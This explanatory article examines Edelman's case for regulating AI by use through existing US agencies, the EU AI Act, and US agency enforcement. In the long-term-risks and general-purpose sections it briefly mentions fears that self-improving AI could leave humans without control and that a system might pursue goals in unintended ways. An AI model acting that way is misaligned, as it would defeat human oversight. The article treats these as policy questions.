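# R. David Edelman's case for governing AI through existing agencies

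## The Obama White House and AI, 2014 to 2016

R. David Edelman, an American technology policy specialist, argues that the US government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) according to its use, one field at a time, through existing laws and agencies. His main statement of that view is a January 2020 essay for the Washington Post. Others want a single AI law for the whole economy (an omnibus law), a new agency whose main task is to regulate AI, or a requirement that companies get government permission before they release the most capable models. Edelman has published little on the subject, and people sometimes credit him with more of the Obama administration's AI work than the record supports.

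Edelman began his career at the State Department, where he helped found the Office of Cyber Affairs and negotiated for the United States on internet issues at the United Nations. From 2010 to 2012 he was a director for international cyber policy on the National Security Council. He then worked as a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and, until January 2017, as Special Assistant to the President for Economic and Technology Policy. He held the latter post at the National Economic Council (NEC), which coordinates economic policy for the president. He then moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he has led research on AI policy. The dates come from MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *R. David Edelman*, and Brookings' *R. David Edelman* lists the same posts.

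### How sectoral regulation works

Most American regulation is organised by field of activity. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency a mandate, such as keeping aircraft safe. The agency then writes detailed rules, checks whether companies follow them and penalises those that do not. The rules apply to a product because of what it does, regardless of how its makers built it. A drone is an aircraft, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has authority over it whether a person or a trained model steers it. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must send that person a notice, whether a clerk or an algorithm made the decision.

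Privacy law shows the system's main weakness. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that compile reports for lenders, insurers, employers and landlords. HIPAA, a 1996 statute, covers health information, but only when it is held by organisations that the law defines. In the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), White House staff called this a "sectoral approach" and contrasted it with Europe's, where general rules restrict the use of data or require consent to it. They thought the American approach left companies freer to innovate, but conceded that it sometimes left uses of information "that fall between sectors" unregulated. For example, hospitals exchanged information with many firms that no health privacy law covered.

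Standards bodies work alongside the agencies but cannot punish anyone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical specifications and testing methods. Regulators can measure products against these standards, but companies follow them by choice unless a law, regulation or contract makes them binding. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described the US preference as voluntary, industry-led standards agreed by consensus, a policy already in federal law.

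### The 2014 review of big data

In January 2014, during a speech on reforming electronic surveillance, President Obama gave his counsellor John Podesta 90 days to study how "big data" would change government, business and private life. The term meant datasets too large, varied or fast-moving for older methods of analysis. Podesta's working group included the secretaries of commerce and energy and the directors of OSTP and the NEC. The group consulted companies, privacy advocates and civil rights groups, held conferences at three universities, and published *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values* on May 1. Officials cautioned in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014) that they had not intended to develop a comprehensive policy on big data.

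The group had set out to study privacy but also found a risk of discrimination. For decades American banks had refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining, in which the neighbourhood served as a stand-in for race. The group warned that companies could now do the same thing to customers, tenants or job applicants with other data, even without intending to. Boston had developed a phone app, Street Bump, that used the phone's motion sensor to report potholes. Poor and elderly residents were less likely to carry smartphones, so the app would have steered repairs towards wealthier districts. The city noticed this before launch and gave the app first to its road inspectors, who covered every part of town. E-Verify, the federal database that employers use to check whether a new hire may work in the country, had a similar problem. A 2009 evaluation found that, at the first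 attempt, it wrongly failed to confirm 0.3 percent of citizens and 2.1 percent of non-citizens.

As a remedy, the group leaned towards regulating what companies do with data once they have it, and holding them responsible for any harm that results. Privacy practice had long relied on notice and consent, in which a company tells people what it will collect and they agree. That works badly when household sensors gather data all day and firms the consumer has never heard of buy and sell it. The group considered deciding whether people get a job, a loan or a home far more serious than sorting them for advertising. Edelman later reasoned about AI in much the same way.

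The six formal recommendations were more mixed:

| Recommendation | Who had to act |
| --- | --- |
| Draft a law based on the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a 2012 White House proposal | Department of Commerce, then Congress |
| Set one national standard for reporting data breaches, in place of 47 state laws | Congress |
| Extend privacy protections to people who are not US persons | Office of Management and Budget, with other agencies |
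| Keep data collected in schools for educational purposes | Federal government, with no single agency named |
| Build the technical expertise to detect discrimination through data analysis, and plan how to investigate it | Department of Justice, Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Equal Employment Opportunity Commission |
| Protect digital content as the law protects its physical equivalent | Congress |

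The request to the four enforcement agencies fits the sectoral model exactly, because they would apply existing civil rights and consumer laws with more staff who understood algorithms. The privacy bill fits it much less well. It listed seven rights that consumers would hold against businesses in general, and the group wanted Congress to enact it because sector-by-sector law left gaps. So the 2014 review is only a partial precedent for relying on existing law.

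The report's appendix names Nicole Wong, R. David Edelman, Christopher Kirchhoff and Kristina Costa as the "principal staff authors", under Podesta's leadership. This supports the speakers' agency Leigh Bureau, whose *R. David Edelman* calls him a co-author, and contradicts Wikipedia, which credits him with leading the work.

The agency also calls the document the country's first "Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Strategy", which is a stretch, because AI was not in the title and officials had said they were not taking a comprehensive approach. Edelman himself later presented the review as work on AI. In the 2020 essay, which MIT's computer science laboratory reposted as *WaPo op-ed*, he recalled that he and his colleagues had "tried to size up how this new technology would change dozens of policy areas". His description has some basis, since AI researchers had invented many of the techniques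 then called big data, as the National Science and Technology Council pointed out in 2016. But the 2014 group was mainly concerned with information about people, and none of its six recommendations deals with the safety of AI-controlled machines.

### Algorithms and civil rights

On May 4, 2016, the White House published a second report on discrimination, *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights*. It consisted largely of case studies in credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice, according to the passage quoted in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016). A summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination* distinguishes two sources of problems, the data fed into an algorithm and the way the algorithm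 works.

Credit shows how the White House set up each problem. Many Americans could not borrow cheaply because their credit files were thin or did not exist, according to the table of contents reproduced by Data Science Central. Lenders could use other kinds of data to assess these people and lend to more of them, but it was difficult to do so without weakening borrowers' rights against discrimination. Nextgov's *White House* (2016) noted that a score that draws on someone's location or social media has more room for error, and that the borrower probably will not know how to get a mistake fixed. In hiring, the same kind of software could undermine a fair process or support it, since recruiters could also use it to look for candidates from underrepresented groups. The White House wanted designers to build fairness in from the start, a principle it called "equal opportunity by design".

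The 2016 White House report on big data discrimination gave regulators much less to do than the 2014 group had. Its purpose was to identify problems and not to offer remedies, according to the White House post quoted in Schneier on Security's *White House Report on Big Data Discrimination* (2016). Its recommendations concerned accountability, standards for the use of data in government and business, and the teaching of ethics to data scientists. *Big Data, Background Checks, and Discrimination* (2016), from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, complained that the report left unclear which institution would have to fix anything. Joshua New (2016), in *The White House is Starting to Get it Right on Big Data*, preferred the report to its predecessor, which he thought had dwelt on hypothetical harms.

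The mathbabe blog post *White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016) credits the report to Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer; DJ Patil, the chief data scientist; and Cecilia Muñoz, who directed domestic policy. No evidence connects Edelman to the report.

### AI in cars, drones and other regulated products

The White House turned from big data to AI in October 2016, when it released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* alongside a separate plan for federally funded AI research. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government, had created a subcommittee on machine learning and AI that May, chaired by Ed Felten of OSTP and Michael Garris of NIST. OSTP organised five public workshops, invited written comments and received 161.

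Edelman is not among the officials the council named. His office, the NEC, had a seat on the subcommittee and co-hosted two of the workshops, one on law and governance in Seattle and one on social and economic effects in New York. He may have contributed, but neither fact shows that he did. NEC staff also contributed to the announcement of the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a follow-up on jobs published that December, again with no mention of Edelman. He discussed automation and retraining, but not AI regulation, in an interview about his move to MIT, the Daily Herald's *What former Obama technology adviser says about on robots, jobs and cyberwarfare*.

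The chapter on regulation contains a test for products, such as cars and aircraft, that are already subject to safety rules. Under this test, policymakers should weigh the risks that AI reduces alongside those it adds. If a risk falls within an existing regulatory regime, they should first ask whether the current rules are adequate or need adapting. Where a new requirement would raise costs or delay a useful product, they should look for a cheaper version that does not sacrifice safety or fair competition. The council gave no equivalent instruction for risks that fall outside every existing regime.

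Its worked example was the Department of Transportation. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for cars and can recall dangerous ones. Human drivers in the United States were involved in roughly one death for every 100 million miles, so an automated car has to handle very rare situations well to match them. Software that simply obeys traffic law will not cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash, as a good driver would. Machine learning is most reliable on cases like those in its training data, which contains few dangerous ones. Commercial airlines pooled incident reports, but the car industry had no comparable system, so developers needed more miles of testing to show that a car was safe.

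The two transport agencies responded with different tools. The FAA wrote a binding rule for small drones, which took effect on August 29, 2016. It allowed commercial flights by aircraft under 55 pounds, in daylight, no higher than 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and away from people. The FAA planned to relax these limits as evidence of safe operation grew, though it had announced no clear path to fully autonomous flight. For automated cars, the Department of Transportation issued a policy in September that was mostly guidance. It gave manufacturers a 15-point safety assessment and the states a model policy, and explained how NHTSA could use its existing powers to interpret rules, grant exemptions for testing and remove unsafe cars from the road. It also discussed new powers that NHTSA might seek, because officials thought that even an experienced regulator's existing authority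 might be insufficient.

The council reported a "general consensus" among public commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable "at this time", and that agencies could adapt their existing rules. Because the commenters were self-selected, this is decent evidence of what interested parties thought in 2016 but weak evidence of what the public thought.

Adapting old rules takes people who understand the technology, so the council asked agencies to recruit technical experts senior enough to influence regulatory decisions. The National Institutes of Health had more than $30 billion a year for research and development, while the Department of Labor had only $14 million. Several of the 23 recommendations assigned tasks to particular agencies. The Department of Transportation was to collect more safety data and keep developing its framework for automated vehicles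 and drones. Every federal agency that used AI in important decisions about individuals was to check that the systems were effective and fair, and agencies that paid for such systems through grants to states and cities were to review the terms of those grants.

### Long-term risks

The council distinguished "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task, from "general" AI, which would match a person across the full range of mental work. It agreed with the prevailing view among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. Some people feared that a sufficiently intelligent system could design a better one, which would design a better one still, until humans lost control. The council concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

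The council reasoned that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The government would build the capacity it might need later by dealing with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and by funding research on longer-term ones. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on whether skills learned from checking a car or a drone carry over to a general-purpose system. The council had little cause to worry about that in 2016, when developers seemed to need a separate method for each application.

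The council did ask for warning signs of general AI. Researchers at the workshops suggested several milestones, most often transfer learning, in which a model applies what it has learned to new tasks. The council's example was a system trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Language models now do all of these things. The council wanted the subcommittee to track such milestones and report on them to senior officials. It also wanted companies to tell the government when one was close, but did not propose requiring this by law.

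## Edelman's 2020 argument for regulating the uses of AI

On January 15, 2019, MIT held its first AI Policy Congress, a day of panels with researchers, former cabinet secretaries and company representatives. Edelman, who directed an MIT project on technology, the economy and national security, told them that "the era of moving fast and breaking everything is over" wherever AI's work depends on public trust, according to MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future*. The phrase plays on an old Facebook motto. In his closing remarks he asked whether "AI governance" was the right framing, since all governance might soon involve AI in some way.

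Another speaker, Jason Furman, who had chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, gave an example of what Edelman might have meant. Some people feared that health insurers would use AI to predict who would fall ill, then refuse to cover them. Furman thought the best remedy was to stop insurers from refusing people because of their medical conditions, as the Affordable Care Act did, rather than to regulate AI. That rule applies equally whether the insurer uses a neural network or a questionnaire.

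Edelman made his own case a year later in the Washington Post, which published his essay on January 13, 2020.

### The guidance he was answering

Six days earlier, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the president, had released draft instructions on AI for every federal agency. A February 2019 executive order had called for them. In *AI That Reflects American Values* (2020), the White House presented them as the first principles of their kind for AI in the private sector. OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) gave the public until March 13 to respond, and OMB issued the final version that November.

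*Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), by OMB's acting director Russell Vought, listed ten principles, including public participation, fairness, and weighing benefits against costs. An agency was to start by identifying the problem and checking whether federal, state or local rules already dealt with it. It was also to compare the AI system with what it would replace, including human error. If the agency found regulation necessary, it could regulate, preferably by setting a performance standard and leaving the design to the company. For lower risks, disclosure or consumer education might be enough. AIhub's *USA releases proposed guidance for regulation of AI applications* (2020) grouped the principles under three goals: engaging the public, limiting regulatory overreach and promoting trustworthy technology.

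Edelman called this "good news". He liked that the principles were procedures for agencies to follow, since governments and companies had already published plenty of ethical aspirations. He also thought the guidance required agencies to "catalogue and defend against the risks" of AI, which is a generous reading. Each agency did have to send OMB a plan, but the template Vought attached had no heading for risks. It covered the agency's legal powers, the information the agency collected, the priority uses of AI in its field, regulatory barriers to AI, and any new rules under consideration.

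Edelman again read the draft generously when he quoted its remark that many AI applications "do not necessarily raise novel issues". He took this as a warning to agencies not to throw out long-standing regulatory principles. But two sentences later Vought wrote that "forbearing from new regulations may be appropriate". Both men believed that much of AI was nothing new. Edelman concluded that consumer protections should continue to apply, while Vought concluded that agencies should hesitate before adding any.

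Edelman objected that the White House guidance left out the government's own use of AI. Governments make some of the decisions that worried him most, such as how to sentence criminals and distribute welfare. Cities including San Francisco and Portland, Oregon, were rushing to ban official use of facial recognition, and he thought the White House was risking public trust by staying silent.

### A tool with many uses

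Edelman called AI "a tool, with innumerable uses", built from upgrades to existing mathematics and code. Because the uses differ so much, the same rule can do a lot of good in one field and a lot of damage in another. The law already covers many of the harms. For example, a lender that discriminates breaks the law whether or not it uses software. Edelman therefore wanted every agency to weigh AI's benefits and harms in its own field and write specific policies.

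The harm a technical fault can do depends on how the system is used. Researchers at MIT had tricked a widely used vision system into mistaking a turtle for a rifle, and had found that another performed poorly at classifying dark-skinned or female faces. A mistake like that is a nuisance in software that sorts holiday photographs, but Edelman was concerned about police work, where it could lead to a wrongful arrest.

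He also compared AI with C++, a programming language used for everything from games to banking software. Nobody complains that the United States has no "C++ policy", and he thought we should be just as sceptical of calls to regulate AI uniformly, put export controls on it or ban it.

A Stanford study panel had reached a similar view before Edelman. It thought that attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided", partly because AI "isn't any one thing". *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the panel with approval. The White House draft shows the difficulty of defining AI. Vought borrowed a definition from a 2018 defence statute that gives five alternatives, one of which is any artificial system "designed to act rationally". An omnibus law has to define AI, and a broad definition will cover a lot of ordinary software, whereas a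 law on mortgage refusals does not have to define AI at all.

Edelman aimed his argument mainly at Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, the new president of the European Commission, had promised AI legislation in her first 100 days. He suggested that the European Parliament present her with 20 or 30 bills instead, each based on existing law and dealing with one part of the economy. This reverses the European Union's procedure, in which the Commission proposes laws and the Parliament amends and votes on them. The EU eventually passed a single law, the AI Act.

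Twenty or thirty bills would be a lot of new law, so Edelman cannot have thought existing law was enough. He wrote that the federal government "urgently needs" to craft "substantive, tailored AI policies", a line that IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, quoted in its summary, *Op-ed*. Dakota Digital Review's *Would Regulation Prevent AI From Becoming an Evil Overlord?* (2021) started from the same point as Edelman, noting that autonomous drones already have to obey the FAA and self-driving cars the traffic laws, but concluded that additional regulation was unnecessary.

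Edelman did not discuss the drawbacks of his approach. A company that sells one prediction system to banks, hospitals and employers would have to comply with three sets of rules, which might define the same term in three different ways. He also did not explain who would deal with uses that no agency covers, a weakness that the 2014 White House review had found in American privacy law.

The essay also gives standards bodies no role. Edelman wanted the United States and its partners to turn more than 30 existing sets of AI principles into "concrete guidance", but he didn't mention NIST or ISO, which do that sort of work. Vought, by contrast, told agencies to prefer voluntary standards and to consider private testing schemes before they proposed regulations. A 1995 statute already requires agencies to use voluntary standards instead of their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical.

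### Lending, housing and the armed forces

Three of Edelman's examples concern what agencies were already doing. The most favourable is "second look" lending, one way to reach people with thin credit files. The lender uses other data, such as the money going in and out of a bank account, only for applicants it would otherwise refuse, so the new data can only improve their chances of getting a loan.

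Edelman wrote that a narrow approach let the CFPB approve such a scheme while preventing lenders from using the same system to deny a typical mortgage. He did not say which decision he meant. Five financial regulators, including the CFPB, had issued a joint statement on December 3, 2019, summarised in Orrick's *Regulators issue joint statement on using alternative data in underwriting* (2019). The regulators thought second-look programmes could widen access to credit, and reminded lenders that fair lending law and the Fair Credit Reporting Act still applied. This policy is milder than the one Edelman described, because it encourages the helpful use and leaves the harmful one to general law.

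The housing example was a warning. Under the Fair Housing Act of 1968, a landlord or lender can be liable for a policy that falls more heavily on one racial group, even if nobody intended it to. In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to make such claims harder to bring. If the claim concerned an algorithm, the defendant would have three new ways to defeat it:

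- show that none of the model's inputs stood in for race or another protected characteristic, and that the model predicted something legitimate, such as risk;
- show that a recognised outside company had created or maintained the model, and that the defendant was using it as intended;
- produce an analysis by a neutral expert who had found the model sound.

HUD denied that this was a special exemption. It reasoned that suing the model's maker could remove the discrimination from the whole industry, whereas suing one landlord would change only that landlord's practice. But under the draft, a landlord could have bought tenant-screening software and blamed the vendor when a rejected applicant complained. Edelman thought the draft would let real estate developers sidestep the law by using "even primitive AI systems". Brookings' *Why a proposed HUD rule could worsen algorithm-driven housing discrimination*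 raised a related concern.

He suggested that the White House's approach might have prevented the mistake, but this seems doubtful. HUD had begun reviewing its regulations in 2017 under two of President Trump's orders on cutting regulation, and Vought told agencies to follow the same two orders when they removed barriers to AI. The example also counts against Edelman's own argument. HUD was an existing agency writing a specific rule about algorithms in its own field, as he recommended, but whether that procedure protects anyone depends on what the agency's leaders want.

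His military example is simpler. A general statement that AI should "aid in the national defense" does not help an officer decide where to use it. A narrower policy can allow AI in the maintenance bay, where it might predict which part of an aircraft will fail next, "without handing it a pistol". The White House guidance did not cover the Department of Defense's own use of AI.

### Explaining a loan, a diagnosis and an autopilot

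Edelman's most developed example is the duty to explain a decision. He wrote that many people read European data protection law as giving everyone a right to a human-readable explanation of an AI system's decisions. He thought this demand was sometimes appropriate and sometimes harmful, and compared a system that diagnoses cancer with an autopilot. A refused loan is a useful third case because the explanation serves a different purpose there.

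Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the CFPB's regulation, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. Applicants need the reasons to correct an error, improve their chances next time or recognise discrimination. A model that gives the lender no usable reasons fails this test, however well it predicts defaults. By contrast, the regulators behind the December 2019 statement noted that lenders can generally explain their use of bank account data to borrowers (OCC, 2019).

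The FDA requires the maker of a new high-risk medical device to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective for its intended use. For many less risky devices, the maker need only show substantial equivalence to one already on the market. Clinical results can satisfy either test for a diagnostic system, even if nobody can say how it reaches its answers. Edelman imagined software that finds enormously complex patterns in a patient's records but cannot explain its conclusion. He thought it should be lawful if it were safe and effective. People already take Tylenol even though scientists are still not entirely sure how it controls pain.

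American law already reflects some of this. Since 2016, Congress has exempted certain software that advises doctors from FDA regulation if it meets several conditions, including that the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. A maker that can explain its system may therefore avoid FDA review, while the maker of an opaque one has to prove that it works. The Tylenol comparison is weak in one respect, because a pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a model trained on one hospital's patients may do worse on another's. An explanation can help a doctor notice this.

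An autopilot has to meet the FAA's requirements before an airliner can carry passengers. A failure that could bring the aircraft down must be extremely improbable, and no single fault may cause one. Manufacturers show this by analysing how each part could fail and by tracing the software back to written requirements. Engineers, inspectors and accident investigators need to understand the system, but passengers get no explanation. Edelman thought "we probably need to understand every decision" an autopilot makes. That is realistic when engineers have written its rules by hand, but much harder with a neural network, because nobody can trace the numbers it learns back to a requirement.

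A uniform right to an explanation would be too strict for some diagnostic systems and of little use for aircraft. This is the essay's best support for regulating by use, but it is a weaker objection to European law than Edelman implied, because the provision on automated decisions is narrower than the "comprehensive" right he described. It covers only fully automated decisions about individuals that have legal or similarly serious effects. It excludes an autopilot's decisions and most diagnoses in which a doctor makes the final decision, so a general law can also distinguish between uses.

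### A new agency could also regulate by use

Edelman opposed uniform rules, but he did not discuss whether the government should create an AI regulator. That is a separate question, because a single agency could write different rules for lenders and hospitals. In June 2020 the venture capitalist and journalist Rob Toews called for a new federal agency to regulate AI, as Dakota Digital Review noted. Such an agency could hire AI specialists once instead of having a dozen departments compete for them, and it could cover uses that no existing regulator oversees. But it would have to learn medicine and aviation from scratch, or share authority with the FDA and FAA and argue over who decides.

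Dakota Digital Review misreads Edelman's argument. It links his essay to the words "tool with applications" and presents sector-by-sector regulation as a rival idea, but Edelman wanted to regulate AI by sector because it has so many uses. MIT CSAIL's copy of the essay and the MIT News notice both use the phrase "a tool, with innumerable uses".

### General-purpose models

The tool comparison works best for a system with one job. A credit-scoring model does nothing until a lender uses it to score someone, and regulators can then regulate the lender. The comparison works worst for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which can draft a letter, discuss a patient's symptoms or write a computer program. The FDA's authority over a product depends largely on whether its maker intends it for a medical purpose. If the maker intends no particular purpose, the FDA may have no authority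 over the model when it is released, and neither will the CFPB or the FAA.

Some risks are present before anyone has chosen a use. Michael Kratsios, US chief technology officer when the White House issued the 2020 guidance, gave an example in a discussion that the consulting firm AlixPartners published after President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Someone might ask a language model how to make a biological weapon from materials sold on Amazon. He called such risks improbable but very serious, and said parts of the industry thought it too early to regulate them. New abilities can also appear unexpectedly, as the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* points out. Developers already test whether their models can help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

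Making a biological weapon is already a crime, but that rule about use applies only once somebody has tried. The developer can test a model and restrict it before release, and no sectoral regulator is in a position to do that for the developer. The C++ comparison fails here as well. Unlike a programming language, which does nothing until a programmer writes something in it, a trained model comes with abilities of its own, including some that its developer never planned.

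People disagree about whether AI is a tool. The historian Yuval Harari says it is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, while Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls that view erroneous. Regulators do not have to settle this. Explosives are tools, used in quarrying and demolition, and US law still requires a licence to manufacture them commercially, whatever the customer plans to do with them. Even if Edelman is right that AI is a tool, he could be wrong that governments should regulate only its uses.

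The objection applies only to the most capable models, and is not a reason to replace the rules for credit scores or autopilots with a single AI law. It is also easier to make now than in January 2020, when most commercial AI systems did one thing. An early hint of the problem came in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The White House draft acknowledged that an AI system might pursue its goals in ways people had not intended, but Vought set aside "general" AI as "more theoretical". Edelman criticised the draft for leaving out government's use of AI and did not comment on its exclusion of general AI.

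Edelman has continued to describe AI this way. In January 2024, more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, he told a real estate conference that people can control AI because it is "just math and code", Inman (2024) reported. The talk was light and aimed at real estate professionals, so it is weak evidence of how he would answer the objection today.

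## Europe's single AI law and the record of US agencies, 2021 to 2026

On April 21, 2021, fifteen months after Edelman's essay, the European Commission went against his advice and proposed a single AI law for the whole European Union. On May 4, Edelman co-hosted a public webinar for the EU's delegation in Washington and discussed the proposal with Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry. He opened by saying that AI was in its "pilot episode" and nowhere near season five, according to *EU-U.S. in the 'Pilot Episode' of AI* (2021), an account by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Sioli argued that binding rules would lead more people and businesses to trust and use AI.

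Edelman's remark could support either waiting, because nobody knows how the series will turn out, or acting early, while there is still time to shape it. The EU's account does not include his opinion of the proposal, so it is not evidence that he had changed his mind.

### How the AI Act sorts systems by use

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. What a company has to do depends mostly on what it intends its system for, a method the EU borrowed from product safety law, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains. These are the categories, with the dates that apply since a set of amendments in July 2026:

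| Category | Examples | Main duties | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Social scoring; reading employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use it | February 2, 2025 |
| High risk because of its use | Filtering job applications, scoring credit, evaluating students | Risk management, representative data, logs, human oversight, an assessment before sale | December 2, 2027 |
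| High risk because of the product it is in | Safety components of medical devices or lifts | The same, combined with the product's existing safety checks | August 2, 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters, video games | None | – |

When drafting the law, the European Commission estimated that 85 percent of AI systems would fall into the last row, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

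The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that has legal effects for them. This right covers the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, but not AI inside regulated products, so a rejected borrower can demand an explanation but an airline passenger cannot. Edelman made a similar distinction in 2020.

The requirements are broad. For example, a provider must train its system on sufficiently representative data, but the law does not specify how much data that is. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical detail. A company that follows their standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it has met the legal requirement. A company can ignore the standards, but must then prove compliance some other way. CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline of August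 2025.

### Why the EU added rules for general-purpose models

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, point out that a general-purpose model is hard to fit into any of the risk categories. The 2021 proposal did little to address this problem. Under it, a company could have built a hiring tool and a spam filter on the same language model, and only the hiring tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements.

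In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), Risto Uuk disputes the popular story that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 caught legislators unprepared. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for rules on these models. By his account, the institute and others pointed out the gap in August 2021, and the Slovenian government, which then chaired the Council of member states, raised the idea of separate treatment that November. France developed the idea further in 2022. Parliament proposed its own tiered rules in June 2023 and agreed on a text with the Council that December. Uuk has an interest in this version, but the dates support him, since officials had already begun to work on the problem when ChatGPT made it urgent.

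Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Unless the model is open-source, the provider must also document it and give information to companies that build on it. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of those models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now order a model off the market or fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the duties, had more than 125 staff in July 2026.

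These rules are the AI Act's clearest departure from regulating AI by its use, because they apply to a developer before anyone has decided how to use the model.

### The 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules, which make up most of the Act, were due to apply from August 2026. By then the standards were still unfinished and some countries had not set up enforcement authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules to the dates in the table. It took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems on sale before the new dates are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design. From December 2, 2026, the amendments also ban apps that make fake nude images of real people.

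They also moved the law some way towards Edelman's position. For machinery, Parliament and the Council adopted what they called "a sectoral approach", in which the Commission will write AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation and most of the AI Act will no longer apply to machines directly. Aircraft, cars and trains had this arrangement from the start. For medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can switch off particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Edelman had suggested 20 or 30 bills, and the Act as passed in 2024 listed 20 product laws that it would work through or alongside.

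So the AI Act is an omnibus law, but only partly the uniform one he feared. It has one definition of AI and puts essentially the same requirements on software that marks exams and software that scores credit. But it leaves most AI alone and some industries to their own regulators. Dragos Tudorache, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, called the draft "a bit of a hybrid" in CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*. The delay does illustrate one drawback of a single law, since under separate laws a late standard for lifts would not have held up the rules for credit scoring.

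### What US agencies did with existing law

The United States had no equivalent statute, so its agencies used their existing powers. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, summed up the policy as "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books."

**Facial recognition in shops.** The FTC Act of 1914 prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. In December 2023 the FTC used it against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had run facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the software produced thousands of false matches, more often in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. It also had to delete the images and any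 algorithms it had built from them.

The FTC reversed itself in another AI case. In 2024 it barred Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, from offering a tool for writing customer reviews, because users could flood the web with fake ones. Two Republican commissioners dissented, one of whom, Andrew Ferguson, objected to treating a tool as illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud. Ferguson became chairman in 2025, and that December the FTC set the order aside. Both sides were applying the same 1914 statute but disagreed about whether it covered a tool or only what people did with it.

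Lenders already had to tell applicants why they were refused credit. In May 2022 the CFPB published a circular stating that a lender cannot use an algorithm if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. A second circular, in September 2023, added that a lender cannot simply tick the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form. If a lender cuts someone's credit because of where they shop, for example, "purchasing history" is too vague a reason. Without waiting for Congress, the CFPB used the circulars to settle how it read the law, though they created no new duty and penalised nobody.

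The FDA has the longest record of regulating AI, through its authority over medical devices. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen for an eye disease caused by diabetes without a clinician interpreting the images. The maker had tested the device on 900 patients at ten clinics, where it correctly identified 87 percent of those who had more than a mild form of the disease and 90 percent of those who did not. By July 2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three quarters of them in radiology. Most had reached the market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which often requires no new clinical trial. An old agency can therefore process many AI devices, but the number it has processed is little evidence of how well they work in hospitals.

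**Housing.** HUD's rule on policies with unintended discriminatory effects has changed with almost every administration. HUD issued it in 2013, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows claims based on such effects. HUD's final 2020 version dropped the defences for algorithms that Edelman had criticised but kept a broader defence for policies that predict risk. A federal judge suspended that version before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 test in 2023. On January 14 HUD (2026) proposed to remove the rule and leave the matter to the courts. It was still a proposal in late April, according to *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026).

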